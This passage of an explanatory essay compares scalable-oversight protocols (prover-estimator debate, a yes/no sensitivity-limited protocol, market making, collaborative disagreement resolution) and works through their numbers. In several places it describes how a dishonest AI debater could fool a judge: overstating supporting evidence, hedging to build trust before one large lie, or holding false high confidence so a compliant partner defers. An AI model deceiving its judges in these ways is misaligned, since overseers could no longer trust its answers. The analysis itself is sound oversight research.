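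Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which favour honesty in theory do not necessarily produce honest models in training. Their abstract also states that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the results instead show a failure to learn. They call the failure structural, yet they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy judging as likely causes. They say the results do not refute the protocol, and they did not test it on hidden flaws.

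The scoring rule may have been part of the problem. A proper scoring rule can make honest uncertainty the best policy but still give a weak model very little incentive to follow it. A model that can tell true claims from false ones 60% of the time loses 0.25 on average by always saying 50%, and 0.24 by saying 60% for the answer it prefers. A difference of 0.01 is easily lost in noise. Saying 50% is also nearly right for a model that knows so little, so the sample debate is better evidence of ignorance than of dishonesty.

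### Answering yes or no instead

The rule against fragile arguments in Li and colleagues' protocol serves the same purpose as stability, but no one has to state a probability. Alice answers yes or no to each smaller claim. Bob's random picks follow fixed weights that he can compute from the structure of the argument, so he doesn't need to know which of her answers are false.

Their measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. For an argument in which all 1,000 claims must be true, it is 1,000, because one error overturns the conclusion. For a majority vote in which Alice says that a share *f* of many claims are true, it is *f*/(*f* − ½). If the conclusion is false and the sensitivity is ρ, each round of picking leads Bob from one false claim to another with probability at least 1/ρ. The table applies this to a debate with three rounds of majority votes.

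| Share of claims Alice says are true | Sensitivity | Least chance of catching a false conclusion in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11 | 1 in 1,331 | About 4,000 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 1 in 11 | 33 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 in 8 | 23 |

The new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can beat any dishonest Alice, but his winning reply may depend in a complicated way on how she lies, so training has to find it. In the new protocol, Bob can use the same simple rule against every lie, and an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, though they have not trained any models. The new guarantee also holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average over many questions,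 which leaves room for dishonesty on a small fraction of them.

Debaters in this protocol don't state probabilities, so neither side can overstate one. But a debater that is 70% sure the door was locked has to answer yes, just like one that is 99% sure, and a user who sees the answer can't tell which it was. At the final claim, Alice wins if her answer matches the human judgement, so her best answer is again the one she expects people to give.

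A debater can also lose under this rule for describing mixed evidence accurately. Suppose the limit on sensitivity is 4, and 55% of the papers on a question support Alice's view. She loses if she reports 55%, but her argument passes if she claims that two thirds support her, even though 17.5% of the papers she counts as support do not support her. If the judge could assess papers, checking ten of those at random would expose her 85% of the time.

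### Predicting where the judge will end up

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger proposed a different use of probabilities. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the process. A second model then shows the person an argument chosen to move their opinion as far as possible from the prediction. The first model does well only if its prediction already accounts for the arguments the second can find. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes the process as trading in a market, where the price of a claim moves until it reflects the traders' collective belief. Each trader optimizes only its next trade, which is meant to give it less reason to plan ahead. That could discourage a debater from hedging on minor points to build up trust for one large lie.

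The predictor should say 70% if the judge will end up 70% sure. A careful judge who knows how little a caretaker's habits can prove might end up at 70%, and would be hard to persuade otherwise after hearing the best arguments on both sides. In that case the method gives an honest number, and the second model fails to change the judge's mind by sounding certain.

Now suppose that the person believes whoever sounds surest, so that the second model can leave them 87% sure of either answer. If the predictor says there is a 70% chance the door was locked, the second model argues that it was open and leaves the person only 13% sure it was locked, which is 57 points away. The predictor's safest number is 50%, however strong the evidence, because it can then miss by only 37 points. That number measures how easily the person can be swayed, which is useful to know but is not the probability that the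 door was locked.

### Dropping the contest

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that have given different answers look for the "crux", the point their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports its confidence as high, medium or low. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

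The experiment used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution, 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could concede, and 57.0% after reading two separate cases. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. The gain was 21 points for one pair of models and 4 points for the other, and a stronger judge did slightly better with debate.

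The judges accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the models had agreed, so their accuracy was nearly the same as the rate at which the models agreed on the correct answer. The better model in each pair was right on 64.6% of these questions by itself, so a judge that knew which model to trust would have done slightly better by adopting its answers without any discussion.

Jiang and colleagues report that the models were well calibrated when they ended up with the right answer and poorly calibrated when they ended up with the wrong one. But the scores may differ mainly because the same stated confidence gets a larger error when the answer is wrong. The paper counts "high" as 75%, which gives a squared error of 0.06 for a right answer and 0.56 for a wrong one. GLM-4.6, one of the four models, scored 0.068 when it switched to the right answer and 0.549 when it switched to the wrong one. If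 its other reports were "medium", it said "high" about 97% of the time in the first case and 96% in the second, so its stated confidence was almost no guide to whether it was right. Claude Sonnet 4's scores suggest that it was somewhat surer when right.

This protocol neither rewards nor penalizes a model for reporting its confidence accurately, and the experiment did not involve any training. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and they say that a dishonest model would be a problem for their method as it is for debate. It might be a worse problem for their method. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and about two in five of those switches took it from the right answer to the wrong one. If a model like this were paired with a dishonest one that always reported high confidence and never changed its answer, it would often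 adopt the false answer, and the judge would then see two models in agreement.
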